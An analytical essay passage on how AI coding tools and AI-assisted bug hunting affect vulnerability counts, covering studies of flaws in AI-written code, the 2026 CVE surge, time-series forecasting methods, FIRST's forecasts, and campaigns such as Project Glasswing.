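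Companies can ease the bottleneck if they stop relying on people for reviews. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers did not withdraw more changes than before. This provides some evidence about ordinary bugs but very little about vulnerabilities, because at a *b* of 0.24 searchers find only about 11% of vulnerabilities within six months.

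In open-source projects, *Comprehension Audits* found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. People who run fleets of agents had a review rate below 30%, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

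The formula shows how much these differences matter. For US Python code at the end of 2024, Daniotti and colleagues' estimates give *s* = 0.29 and, if their 3.6% increase in commits also applies to lines, *m* = 1.036. For He and colleagues' company in April 2026, *s* is about 0.9 and *m* about 2.2. The table gives the introduction rate as a multiple of what it would be without AI:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 |
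|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Python, end of 2024 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| One company, April 2026 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

In the first case, AI mostly replaced code that people would have written anyway, so it hardly changed the number of flaws. In the second case, programmers add 60% more flaws even if AI-written code is safer than human code. Better models alone would bring the number of flaws back down only if *r* fell below about 0.4.

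### Flaws in code that people attribute to AI

Some programmers mention in a comment that an AI tool wrote their code. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot". They found 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, of which they could analyse 7,117. The scanner CodeQL found no weakness in 87.9% of those. Python files had weaknesses most often, at 16% to 19% for the two main tools, compared with about 9% for JavaScript and 3% to 7% for TypeScript.

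The 87.9% is hard to interpret because the study had no human-written code for comparison, and a "weakness" could be a file that the program never closed. The study also assumed that everything after the comment was AI-written, but the typical first weakness came 43 lines below the comment, where a person may have written the code. Over 90% of the files came from versions of ChatGPT from early 2024 or before.

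The paper's lowest reported density is one weakness per 1,739 lines, for Copilot's Python code, but its totals for that group (238 weaknesses in 38,697 lines) give one per 163 lines. The published figure may be an average over files. Across all groups, the totals give about 3.4 weaknesses per thousand lines.

AI produces insecure code much less often in response to real requests than on security benchmarks. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study of 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that developers had obtained from GPT models in actual use. Using scanners and manual checks, the researchers found 56 vulnerabilities, or about one per 41 pieces. Early Copilot's failure rate was much higher, at around 40%, probably because the researchers who tested it had chosen risky tasks.

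Studies of newer agents have examined their pull requests. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a scanner on 675 security-related pull requests and found that 15.4% added at least one finding. The affected pull requests had a median of three findings and a maximum of 109. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that nobody had discussed, and 98.5% of them left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged. The two results are compatible because security work touches riskier code. An unchanged count can also mean that one flaw replaced another. In one group of these pull requests, 1.21% introduced a certain type of flaw and 1.10% fixed the same type.

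### Who introduced the flaws behind CVEs

Wang and colleagues started from known vulnerabilities instead. They collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs, each with the flawed code and its repaired version, and used their classifier to decide whether a person or an AI had written each version. People had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities. For each language the researchers subtracted AI's share of the repairs from its share of the introductions:

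| Language | AI's share of introductions minus its share of repairs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rust | +0.4 |
| Scala | +1.1 |
| C | +2.5 |
| C++ | +2.7 |
| PHP | +4.9 |
| C# | +7.6 |

A positive number means that AI's share of introductions was larger than its share of repairs. However, a later part of the paper tracks both shares over time and reports that AI's share of repairs was 3 to 5 points higher in 2022 and stayed higher afterwards. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

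The classifier's errors are a more basic problem. If it labels 29% of human code as AI-written, it could attribute nearly a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI even if AI caused none. Errors of this size also hide real differences. If AI writes 30% of the code and its code has twice the density of vulnerabilities as human code, the measured ratio would be only 1.3.

Wang and colleagues also found that the flaws they attributed to AI were about as severe as the others, but attackers could reach 87% of them over a network, compared with 81% of human flaws. Most of the AI flaws involved careless handling of input, and only 9.6% involved access control, where coding agents did badly in controlled tests. That contrast may come partly from the method, because a forgotten check leaves no flawed lines for a classifier to examine.

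### Tracing a CVE back to a coding tool

Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, uses signatures instead of a classifier. It has tracked vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025, and its name refers to vibe coding, in which people let AI write whole programs and barely read the result. The software handles each vulnerability in five steps:

1. It takes the advisory, the public notice of the flaw, from databases such as the NVD and GitHub's own.
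2. It looks for the commit that repaired the flaw, by following links in the advisory or searching GitHub for its identifier.
3. It runs git blame, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, on the code that the repair touched. This yields the commits that may have introduced the flaw.
4. It checks those commits for the signature of a coding tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
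5. A language model works out from the repair what the flaw was, then judges whether each signed commit caused it. If the model considers all of them unrelated or unlikely causes, the software drops the case.

One confirmed case is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can connect to chat services. A commit with Claude Code's signature was meant to let only approved users give the assistant instructions, but it identified users by display name, which anyone could change to match an approved user's.

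The project confirmed 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds about 18 from 2025, for a total of 74. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives that total as of 20 March, out of 43,849 advisories, so the March figure covers only about twenty days. By 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab's dashboard showed 78 cases out of 46,831 advisories. The number of cases more than doubled each month, but three months are too few to establish a trend, and both the use of signed tools and the project's own software were changing.

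Of the 35 cases in March, 27 involved Claude Code and 4 involved Copilot. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's suggestions leave nothing to detect. The counts therefore do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

### Whether the true number is five to ten times higher

Zhao calls the count a lower bound because the software can find only vulnerabilities that have a public fix and come from signed AI code in public projects. He told The Register that if AI had caused only 74 of about 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would have to be orders of magnitude safer than human code, since Claude Code alone signs more than 4% of public commits. He does not find that credible and attributes the low count to cases the software fails to detect.

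The blind spots are real, but the count is less surprising than he suggests. Only 24% of the advisories had a repair to trace, so the 78 cases are 0.7% of about 11,200. More importantly, most reported flaws are old. If flaws last 4.1 years on average, as in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data, only about 22% of those found today are less than a year old. Claude Code's share of commits averaged about 2% over the past year if it rose steadily from zero to 4%. If its code had the same flaw density as human code, it should then account for about 0.4% of the flaws found today. The observed 0.7% includes other tools, and flaws may surface sooner in new projects, so we can't estimate *r* from this rough calculation. It does show that we should expect few cases even if AI-written code is no safer than human code.

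Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. His main example is OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI-written code. Its developers had removed most of the AI signatures, so Zhao's project could confirm only about 20 cases there.

If AI caused all 300, OpenClaw would raise the total from 74 to about 354, nearly five times the confirmed number, even if no cases were missed elsewhere. The lower end of the estimate could therefore come almost entirely from one project. For the total to reach ten times the confirmed number, the other projects would need about 440 cases, compared with 54 confirmed. That would require other programmers to remove or omit signatures on a similar scale. Many probably do, since Copilot's suggestions never have one, but one extreme project is weak evidence of how common this is.

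Other errors can inflate the project's numbers, so the project goes too far in calling them a "strict lower bound". Its first screening is right about 80% of the time, according to Georgia Tech SSLab's code page, and the later investigation can also be wrong. A commit with an AI co-author may contain lines that a person wrote. When a repair only adds a missing check, there is no faulty line to trace, and git blame may point to the wrong commit.

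Even ten times the confirmed number would be 1.7% of the advisories. AI-written code therefore accounts for very little of the growth in disclosures up to March 2026, although its share should rise as the code ages and people examine it.

### Software that never gets a CVE

The forecasting team at FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, argues that AI leads people to create more software for one user or one task, and that flaws in such software never receive a CVE. For example, a shop owner who once bought a stock-tracking program can now have an agent write one. Like a company's internal tools, that program falls outside the CVE catalogue, and probably nobody is looking for its flaws.

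Claude Code added more than 30.7 billion lines to public repositories in 90 days, according to an analytics website cited by The Register. Even at 0.01 flaws per thousand lines, far below most published densities, that much code would contain about 300,000 flaws. Much of this output may be data or copied files, and the figure excludes private code. Still, only 74 CVEs had been confirmed for all AI tools.

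How much these flaws matter depends on how long people keep the software and whether strangers can reach it. Suppose people write a million small programs a year, each with one flaw, and delete them after a week. Only about 19,000 flaws are then in use at any time. With a yearly discovery rate of 0.24, the chance that anyone finds a given flaw within its week is about 0.5%. If people instead keep the programs running for five years, the number of flaws in use grows towards several million, but the CVE count doesn't change.

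As Zhao points out, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so attackers may not need to study each program separately. Obscure programs could then be easier to attack than you would expect from their small number of users, at least if they are connected to the internet. A forecast of the world's latent stock of vulnerabilities has to include this software, even though a forecast of CVEs can leave it out.

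### New code in new projects

AI-written and human-written code tend to come from different kinds of projects and programmers. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. In Wang and colleagues' data, the ten projects with the highest share of AI code averaged 2,660 files, compared with 15,360 for the ten with the lowest. According to Utrecht University, less experienced programmers use AI the most. Small, new projects with inexperienced authors might have more flaws than others even without AI.

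A difference in code age can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose AI-written and human code start with the same flaw density, so that *r* is 1, and flaws last 4.1 years on average before they are found. If the AI code is one year old and the human code five, searchers will have found about 22% of the AI code's flaws and 70% of the human code's. The AI code would then look about three times safer by known flaws, but nearly three times worse by hidden flaws if those could be counted.

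A fair comparison would follow AI-written and human commits from the same project and month for the same length of time. Public repositories are poorly suited to this because the "human" group would include AI-written code that isn't labeled as such. A company that logs its programmers' use of AI tools, like the one in He and colleagues' study, could make the comparison much better. It would have to wait a long time or search much more thoroughly than usual, because at the historical discovery rate nearly four-fifths of the flaws written in April 2026 would still be hidden a year later.

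## The CVE record and the forecasts made from it

AI-written code accounted for very few of the CVEs disclosed up to March 2026, but the total was already rising and then rose faster than in any year since at least 2020. Epoch AI's table, which dates each CVE by when it became public, lists 47,801 for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to 5 December.

| Year | CVEs published | Change from the year before |
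|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | |

Most of the growth in 2026 came in the second half. The monthly count was 4,275 in January and 7,815 in June, then rose by between 14% and 26% a month to reach 17,001 in October. November's count was 17,223, only 1% higher.

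Other counts of the same catalogue differ. For 2025, the vulnerability researcher Jerry Gamblin counted 48,185, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), while Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) gives 49,972. The gaps can be proportionally larger for single months. Google's security researchers counted 5,045 in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), while Epoch AI has 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months. The monthly total therefore roughly doubled by Google's count and nearly tripled by Epoch AI's, perhaps because the two treat dates or withdrawn entries differently.

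### Growth without new flaws

The catalogue grows when people find more flaws, and also when organisations assign identifiers to more of the flaws they already know about. Leverett and colleagues noticed jumps in the yearly totals around 2005 and 2017, and a smaller one in 2014. They mention a push in 2017 to publish old vulnerabilities, which would raise the count without any change in software. Their machine-learning models forecast best when they used only data from 2017 onwards.

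Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a segmented Poisson model, which estimates when the growth rate changed, to monthly CVE counts since 2017. Growth sped up in October 2022, too early for AI tools to be the cause. Epoch AI counts 1,839 CVEs that month, down from 2,141 in September, so the date marks a change in slope rather than a jump, and it may be wrong by several months. The 40% rise in 2024 was partly due to the Linux project becoming a CNA.

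The largest known change of this kind came in early 2026. GitHub keeps its own database of security advisories for open-source software, and many entries had a GitHub identifier but no CVE. It enlarged the team that handles them and began to backfill, which means issuing CVE identifiers now for vulnerabilities that were already public. VulnCheck also took on more work as a "CNA of last resort", which gives identifiers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared the main issuers' counts for January to April:

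| Issuer | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

In Epoch AI's data, the total for these four months rose by 4,323 between the two years. GitHub and VulnCheck's combined count rose by 4,339, slightly more than the net increase. Some of their growth may be work that moved from other issuers. Gamblin says MITRE's count fell because more companies now assign CVE IDs to their own flaws, but VulnCheck may also have taken on cases that MITRE would once have handled.

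Gamblin concluded that the catalogue was expanding its coverage and that software had not suddenly become less secure. The second conclusion is surely right, since four months is far too short for new code to have such an effect. But backfill can't be the whole explanation for GitHub. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) quotes a GitHub manager who said that the number of people reporting flaws and the number of projects they reported on had both more than doubled from one quarter to the next. Backfilling old advisories would not bring in new reporters. Nobody has published a split of GitHub's 4,313 between old advisories and new reports. It would help forecasters, because a backfill ends when the old advisories run out, while new reports may continue.

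Gamblin put AI-discovered CVEs at less than 1% of the total, and VulnCheck had tracked 40 credited to Anthropic's researchers in 2026. These figures probably undercount AI discoveries, since finders don't have to mention the tools they used.

### The months after April

Cataloguing explains much less of the surge that followed. Epoch AI (2026) looked only at high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large vendors and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. This group excludes VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for its own products, so GitHub's backfill doesn't affect the count. In June these organisations published more than 3.5 times as many of these CVEs as in their busiest month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Across all CNAs, the equivalent rise was only 41%, from 2,926 in March to 4,125 in June. The surge therefore began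 at the big software makers, whereas the growth in early 2026 had come mostly from GitHub and VulnCheck.

Figures for individual suppliers agree with this. VulnCheck's *AI assisted vulnerability discovery* reports that by about mid-May, vulnerability counts were up on the year before by 563% for Chrome, 181% for VMware, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla. Microsoft's increase came later. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from the security group Cisco Talos showing that Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerabilities a month before June, then listed 975 in its September release and 1,415 in October's. Microsoft thus accounted for more than a tenth of the rise in the monthly total between April and October.

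The monthly CVE count tripled between April and November, which is too fast for worse code to explain most of the rise. In the earlier model of a growing code base, doubling the number of new flaws raised the first year's discoveries by only about 5%. Most of the rise must therefore come from faster searching or fuller cataloguing, and the timing and the pattern across vendors favour searching. Better tools may not be the only reason. Epoch AI points out that interest in looking for bugs also grew, and a vendor can raise its own count by assigning CVE numbers to flaws that it used to fix silently.

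### Why growth nearly stopped in November

The calendar partly explains November's slowdown. CNAs keep business hours, and Gamblin found only 8.1% of publications on weekends. The count per weekday rose by 6%, from 773 in October, which had 22 weekdays, to 820 in November, which had 21. That is still slower than the 14% rise from September to October on the same measure. November also contains the American Thanksgiving holiday, and its count was below October's in four of the previous six years.

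The number of CVEs rated high or critical fell from 8,492 to 7,995, while the number without a score rose from 866 to 1,493. The fall will shrink if some of the unscored CVEs are later rated high or critical.

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, and November may be the start of that. The model of a fixed stock of flaws also predicts this. However, the count would also stop growing if the people who process reports had reached their limit. Empirical Security describes publication as a human process in which CNAs argue over what counts and can't always address everything they receive. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) record concern that AI tools were increasing the volume of reports and changing how CNAs handle them. The pace of repairs could also limit the count if software makers prefer to publish a flaw together with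 its patch.

The number of identifiers that CNAs have reserved but not yet published could help decide between these explanations. If searchers are running out of flaws, new reservations should fall. If publication is the bottleneck, reservations should keep growing while publications stay flat. This count would not include reports that are stuck before anyone has reserved an identifier.

The first five days of December brought 3,291 CVEs, or 823 per weekday, almost the same weekday rate as in November. Five weeks of data are not much evidence of a plateau, since Firefox 1.0's vulnerability count stayed almost flat for 20 months and then climbed again.

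### How time-series forecasts work

Time-series models project the past pattern of the count forward, sometimes with the help of a few other data series.

Exponential smoothing is the simplest common method. It keeps a running level, which serves as the forecast for the next month, and corrects the level when the real count arrives:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

With α = 0.3, a previous level of 4,000 and a monthly count of 5,000 give a new level of 4,300. The latest month has a weight of 0.3, the month before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. Fuller versions smooth the monthly increase and the seasonal pattern in the same way.

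The basic version always lags behind a rising count. Starting from April's 5,649 and updating the level every month with α = 0.3 would have given a November forecast of 12,610, which is 27% too low, even with October's count included. Adding October's rise of 2,079 to October's count would have given 19,080, which is 11% too high. A responsive setting will catch a surge sooner than a cautious one but will overshoot when the surge ends.

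SARIMAX models forecast changes in the count. The name stands for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variables, and the procedure is simpler than it sounds:

1. Replace each month's count with its difference from the month before, which removes a steady trend.
2. If there is a seasonal pattern, also subtract the figure for the same month a year earlier.
3. Predict the next difference from recent differences and from the model's own recent errors, with weights that the software estimates from past data.
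4. Add the effect of any outside variable, such as the number of people reporting flaws.
5. Add the predicted difference back to the last count to get the forecast.

Suppose ARIMA, the version of the model without seasonal patterns or outside variables, predicts the next change in the CVE count as half the last change plus 0.3 times the last error. The count rose by 991 from May to June 2026, to 7,815. If there was no earlier error, the model adds 496 and forecasts 8,311 for July. The actual count was 9,756, so the change was 1,941 and the error was 1,445. For August, the model adds 0.5 × 1,941 + 0.3 × 1,445, or 1,404, and forecasts 11,160. The actual count was 12,252.

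Leverett and colleagues added a leading indicator, the date on which someone reserved each identifier. They treated reserved CVEs as a queue:

expected publications = (identifiers waiting + new ones expected) × share published within the period

If 5,000 reserved identifiers are not yet public, CNAs will probably reserve another 12,000 in the next three months, and 60% normally become public within that time, the forecast is 60% of 17,000, or 10,200. The method's weaknesses are that CNAs reserve some identifiers speculatively and never use them, and that the analyst must still forecast the new reservations.

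Their best method for a full year used the serial numbers in the identifiers. If someone has seen *k* numbers and the highest is *M*, the standard estimate of how many exist is M + M/k − 1. For example, if the highest of four numbers is 100, the estimate is 124. With thousands of CVEs visible, the estimate is only slightly above the highest number. This works because a high number implies that the lower ones exist too, even if they aren't public yet.

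The team tested its methods by making forecasts as if from past dates, for periods that ended between September 2018 and September 2020. The table gives typical errors, calculated from the published squared logarithmic errors. When these typical errors are small, they are close to percentage errors.

| Period forecast | Best method | Its typical error | Error from repeating the previous period's count |
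|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Bayesian ridge regression | 17% | 23% |
| 3 months | Bayesian ridge regression | 10% | 16% |
| 6 months | Random forest | 9% | 14% |
| 12 months | Serial numbers | 6% | 12% |

The forecasts in the first three rows came from machine-learning methods that took the queue forecast as an input. A year is easier to forecast than a month because random variation largely averages out over a year. On 25 March 2026, for instance, CNAs published 619 CVEs, compared with a daily average of about 170, mostly because three CNAs released large batches that day.

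Leverett and colleagues state that their yearly forecasts came within 3% on average. Their figure is lower than the 6% in the table, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in their average. More importantly, they made a forecast every ten days, so the one-year periods overlap heavily. The 72 test periods cover only about three separate years, all after the step in 2017. The test shows how well the methods work when the publication process is stable, but it included no year like 2026.

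### From past errors to a prediction interval

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Leverett and colleagues calculated theirs from the spread of past forecasting errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 3,000 and follow a bell curve, a forecast of 50,000 has a 90% interval of 50,000 ± 1.645 × 3,000, or about 45,100 to 54,900. The interval is reliable only to the extent that future errors resemble past ones.

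For quantities that grow by percentages, it often makes more sense to set the range by multiplying and dividing the forecast by a factor, so the range extends further above the forecast than below it. FIRST, whose forecasting team Leverett leads, switched to a range of this shape for 2026 but calls it a confidence interval. Strictly, a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about an average. Leverett and colleagues had recommended prediction intervals because these also include the scatter of individual outcomes.

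### FIRST's forecasts for 2026

For 2025, FIRST (2025) forecast 45,505 CVEs, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000, or about 10% either way. The count reached the top of that range on 31 December, ending the year at 49,972, according to Computer Weekly. The point forecast was therefore 9% too low. FIRST reports a lower average error of 7.48% for its yearly predictions, which may be because it averages several forecasts or uses a slightly different total. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) credits that accuracy to FIRST's new model, but FIRST introduced that model only for 2026.

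In February, FIRST (2026) forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, a factor of 1.98 either side of the median. The actual total is quite likely to exceed the upper limit, since it would reach about 124,000 at November's pace. By 5 December, only 8,325 more CVEs would fit under the limit, so the total would stay below it only if the daily rate fell 44% below November's for the rest of the month. Using FIRST's counting method wouldn't bring the total closer to the forecast, since FIRST's total for 2025 was higher than Epoch AI's.

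The organisation published several figures for the same year, and news reports have mixed them up:

| Forecast for 2026 | Date | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast, according to Search Engine Journal (2025) | Early 2025 | Over 51,000 |
| Median of the yearly model | February 2026 | 59,427 |
| Sum of the monthly model's forecasts | February 2026 | 43,757 |
| Mid-year update | June 2026 | About 66,000 |
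| Projection from November's pace | December 2026 | About 124,000 |

According to the mid-year update, CVEs were running 46.3% above forecast. That figure comes from Gamblin's analysis in May, which compared the 20,293 CVEs from January to April with the monthly model's 13,873. Gamblin probably used the monthly model because the median forecast covers the whole year and has no monthly breakdown. But the monthly model's total of 43,757 was 26% below the median and also below the actual count for 2025. Spreading the median over the year in the monthly model's proportions gives 18,841 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual count was only 8% higher.

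The June revision raised the yearly forecast by about 10% from the median of 59,427. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, puts the 46.3% next to that median, which wrongly suggests that the yearly forecast had already failed badly.

Even the 46.3% depends on the choice of denominator, which here is the forecast. Gamblin also gives an average error of 30.6% for the same four months, calculated by dividing each month's miss by the actual count. When a forecast is too low, dividing by the actual count keeps the error below 100%, however bad the forecast is.

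Gamblin made the new forecast by exponential smoothing of daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026. He had intended to use a program that selects an ARIMA model automatically, but it wasn't available for his version of Python. His exact total was 65,632, with no interval around it:

| Month of 2026 | Revised forecast | Actual count | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 1.3 |
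| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 1.4 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1.7 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 2.2 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 2.6 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 2.9 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 3.1 |

The forecast was nearly flat after a large jump, and the year's total passed it around 18 September. When FIRST published the update in June, May's count was already 28% above the forecast for that month. Gamblin's main caveat was that volumes could be lower if GitHub's backfill ended. He also expected AI-assisted auditing to matter much more in the second half of the year, but a smoothing formula cannot incorporate that expectation.

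By June, the forecasting team was giving AI more weight. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, lists AI-assisted discovery and the clearing of backlogs as causes of the rise in CVEs. The team also argued in its update that the number of urgent vulnerabilities had stayed largely flat.

### What one miss says about a 90% interval

A well-calibrated 90% interval misses one year in ten, so a single miss proves little. How much it should change someone's view depends on their prior beliefs. Suppose someone thought there was an 80% chance that FIRST's intervals were sound, with 5% of outcomes above the upper bound, and a 20% chance that they were too narrow, with 25% above it. After one miss on the high side, their estimate of the chance that the intervals are sound should fall to 44%.

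The 2025 count ended at the very top of the forecast range, which somewhat strengthens the case against the intervals. But FIRST changed its method between the two forecasts, and both results reflect the same growing catalogue, so they are not two independent failures.

The shape of the interval is easier to criticise. Its limits are equal factors above and below the median, which suggests a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If so, FIRST's forecast implied about a 4% chance of a total of 124,000 or more and about a 34% chance of a total below 2025's. The lower limit would have meant a fall of 40% in one year, although the count had risen every year since 2020. Leverett told Computer Weekly that the new method takes into account that an increase is more likely than a decrease. The forecast did make an increase more likely, but a one-in-three chance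 of a decrease still seems far too high, and some of that probability should have gone to high totals. He also said there was a 10% chance of more than 118,000, but a 90% interval with equal tails leaves 5% above its upper limit.

Still, the wide interval was a large improvement on the previous year's. The interval score, a standard measure of interval forecasts, is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. With an outcome of 124,000, FIRST's interval scores about 214,000, while a range of 10% either side of the same median, like the one for 2025, would score nearly 1.2 million. FIRST also described totals of 70,000 to 100,000 as entirely possible, so readers had some warning to plan for more than the median.

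### What a trend model can know about a new tool

A time-series model can account for a new discovery tool only after the tool has changed the CVE count. Adding an outside variable in SARIMAX doesn't solve this, because the variable's effect is estimated from past data, and as of February 2026 that data included no period in which anyone had searched for vulnerabilities with a model like Mythos. Reserved CVE identifiers could give a few weeks' warning, but not a year's.

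Judgement can fill part of the gap. Suppose the forecasters had thought there was a 20% chance of a tool that would double the median to about 119,000, with the same spread around it. The chance of exceeding 117,673 would then have been about 14% instead of 5%. The 20% would have to come from people who follow AI development, not from the CVE record, and those people would probably disagree about it.

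FIRST's forecasts for later years now look badly out of date. In February it forecast medians of 51,018 CVEs for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, with an upper limit of nearly 193,000 for 2028. It called this continued growth, though both medians are lower than the one for 2026. A year at November 2026's rate would produce about 207,000 CVEs, four times the median for 2027.

Refitting the models to the new data gives no clear answer either. The simple smoothing formula with α = 0.3, updated through November, projects about 168,000 for 2027. Extending the average monthly rise since May gives about 363,000. Both forecasts are consistent with the same eleven months of data, and the choice between them depends on how much weight the analyst gives one flat month. If searchers are already running out of old flaws, even the lower figure may be too high.

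## AI bug-hunting campaigns as evidence of how many flaws remain

Each AI bug-hunting campaign samples the latent flaws in a particular body of code, so it can be a better guide than the CVE count to whether searchers are running out of old flaws. Any estimate of the remaining flaws based on such a sample depends on how much code the searchers covered and how many of the flaws they reported were real.

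### What the campaigns found

Project Glasswing has by far the largest total. In a survey of some of its partners, they reported verifying at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's figures in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That total exceeds the number of CVEs published worldwide in 2026 up to 5 December, so most of these flaws almost certainly have no CVE. Many will never get one, because they are probably in systems that the partners run only for themselves. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, in the systems its services depend on, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

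The 129,000 figure can't be converted into a density without knowing how much code the partners searched. Outsiders also can't check the figure. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized Anthropic in June for asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details.

Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects are easier to follow, because a public dashboard tracks them. The table compares the dashboard's totals for 2 November, from Anthropic (2026), with those for 22 May, which come from Anthropic's May update and from a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026):

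| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before human review. Anthropic added about 3,100 candidates between May and early September and another 11,800 by 2 November. Candidates don't appear to be running out, but the search also began using newer models during those months, so the effort wasn't constant.

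Searches of Firefox show how much a change of model can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148. Anthropic reports that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. The searches were only two versions apart, so most of the 271 were probably already present during the first search. If all of them were, the first search found at most 7.5% of the flaws. The second search may also have been more thorough, so the better model may not account for the whole difference.

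The dashboard lists one public CVE for the encryption library OpenSSL and 13 for wolfSSL, a library that does the same job, although two of those 13 refer to the same finding. OpenSSL may have fewer flaws left because people have searched it harder. But Anthropic lists a CVE only after the disclosure window has closed, so there could be other OpenSSL findings that are not listed yet.

Microsoft's releases for September and October covered 2,390 vulnerabilities, about two years' worth at the pace before June. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), an analysis for Cisco Talos, attributes most of the wider surge to old code in widely used products. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Microsoft takes part in Glasswing and has its own discovery tool. The monthly totals alone don't show how many of the flaws AI found or how much code Microsoft searched, so they are weak evidence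 about how many remain.

### How many of the finds are real

By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's candidate flaws in open-source software and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Applying that rate to all 37,966 candidates would give about 35,800 real flaws, which is probably an overestimate. Anthropic prioritises severe findings, so the reviewed candidates aren't a random sample. The 94.2% also includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

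Duplicates inflate the total further. Anthropic's ledger, its public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report, had 2 duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts duplicates at 4.4% of all findings. But the ledger contains only 7,349 findings, and duplicates make up 23% of those. If duplicates are equally common among the other candidates, the total falls from 37,966 to about 29,300 distinct findings, of which perhaps 27,600 are real.

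Maintainers can be much harder to convince than security firms. Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, dismissed three as false alarms and classed the other as an ordinary bug. Curl later received reports from OSS Scanner, a service that sends Anthropic's findings to volunteering projects without human review. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Curl thus confirmed 24% of the reports it had assessed.

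The standards differ, because a firm checks whether a bug is real, while a maintainer also asks whether it matters for security in that project. The share of reports that are correct also depends on how many flaws remain in the code. Suppose a scan finds every real flaw and raises ten false alarms in each project of a certain size. In a neglected project with 150 real flaws, 94% of the reports would be correct, compared with 23% in a project with only three. The same tool could therefore have a high rate on average and a low one on curl, which is among the most heavily tested programs and had already received hundreds of fixes as a result of earlier AI tools. Curl's low rate is then a sign that it has few flaws left of the kinds Mythos can find.

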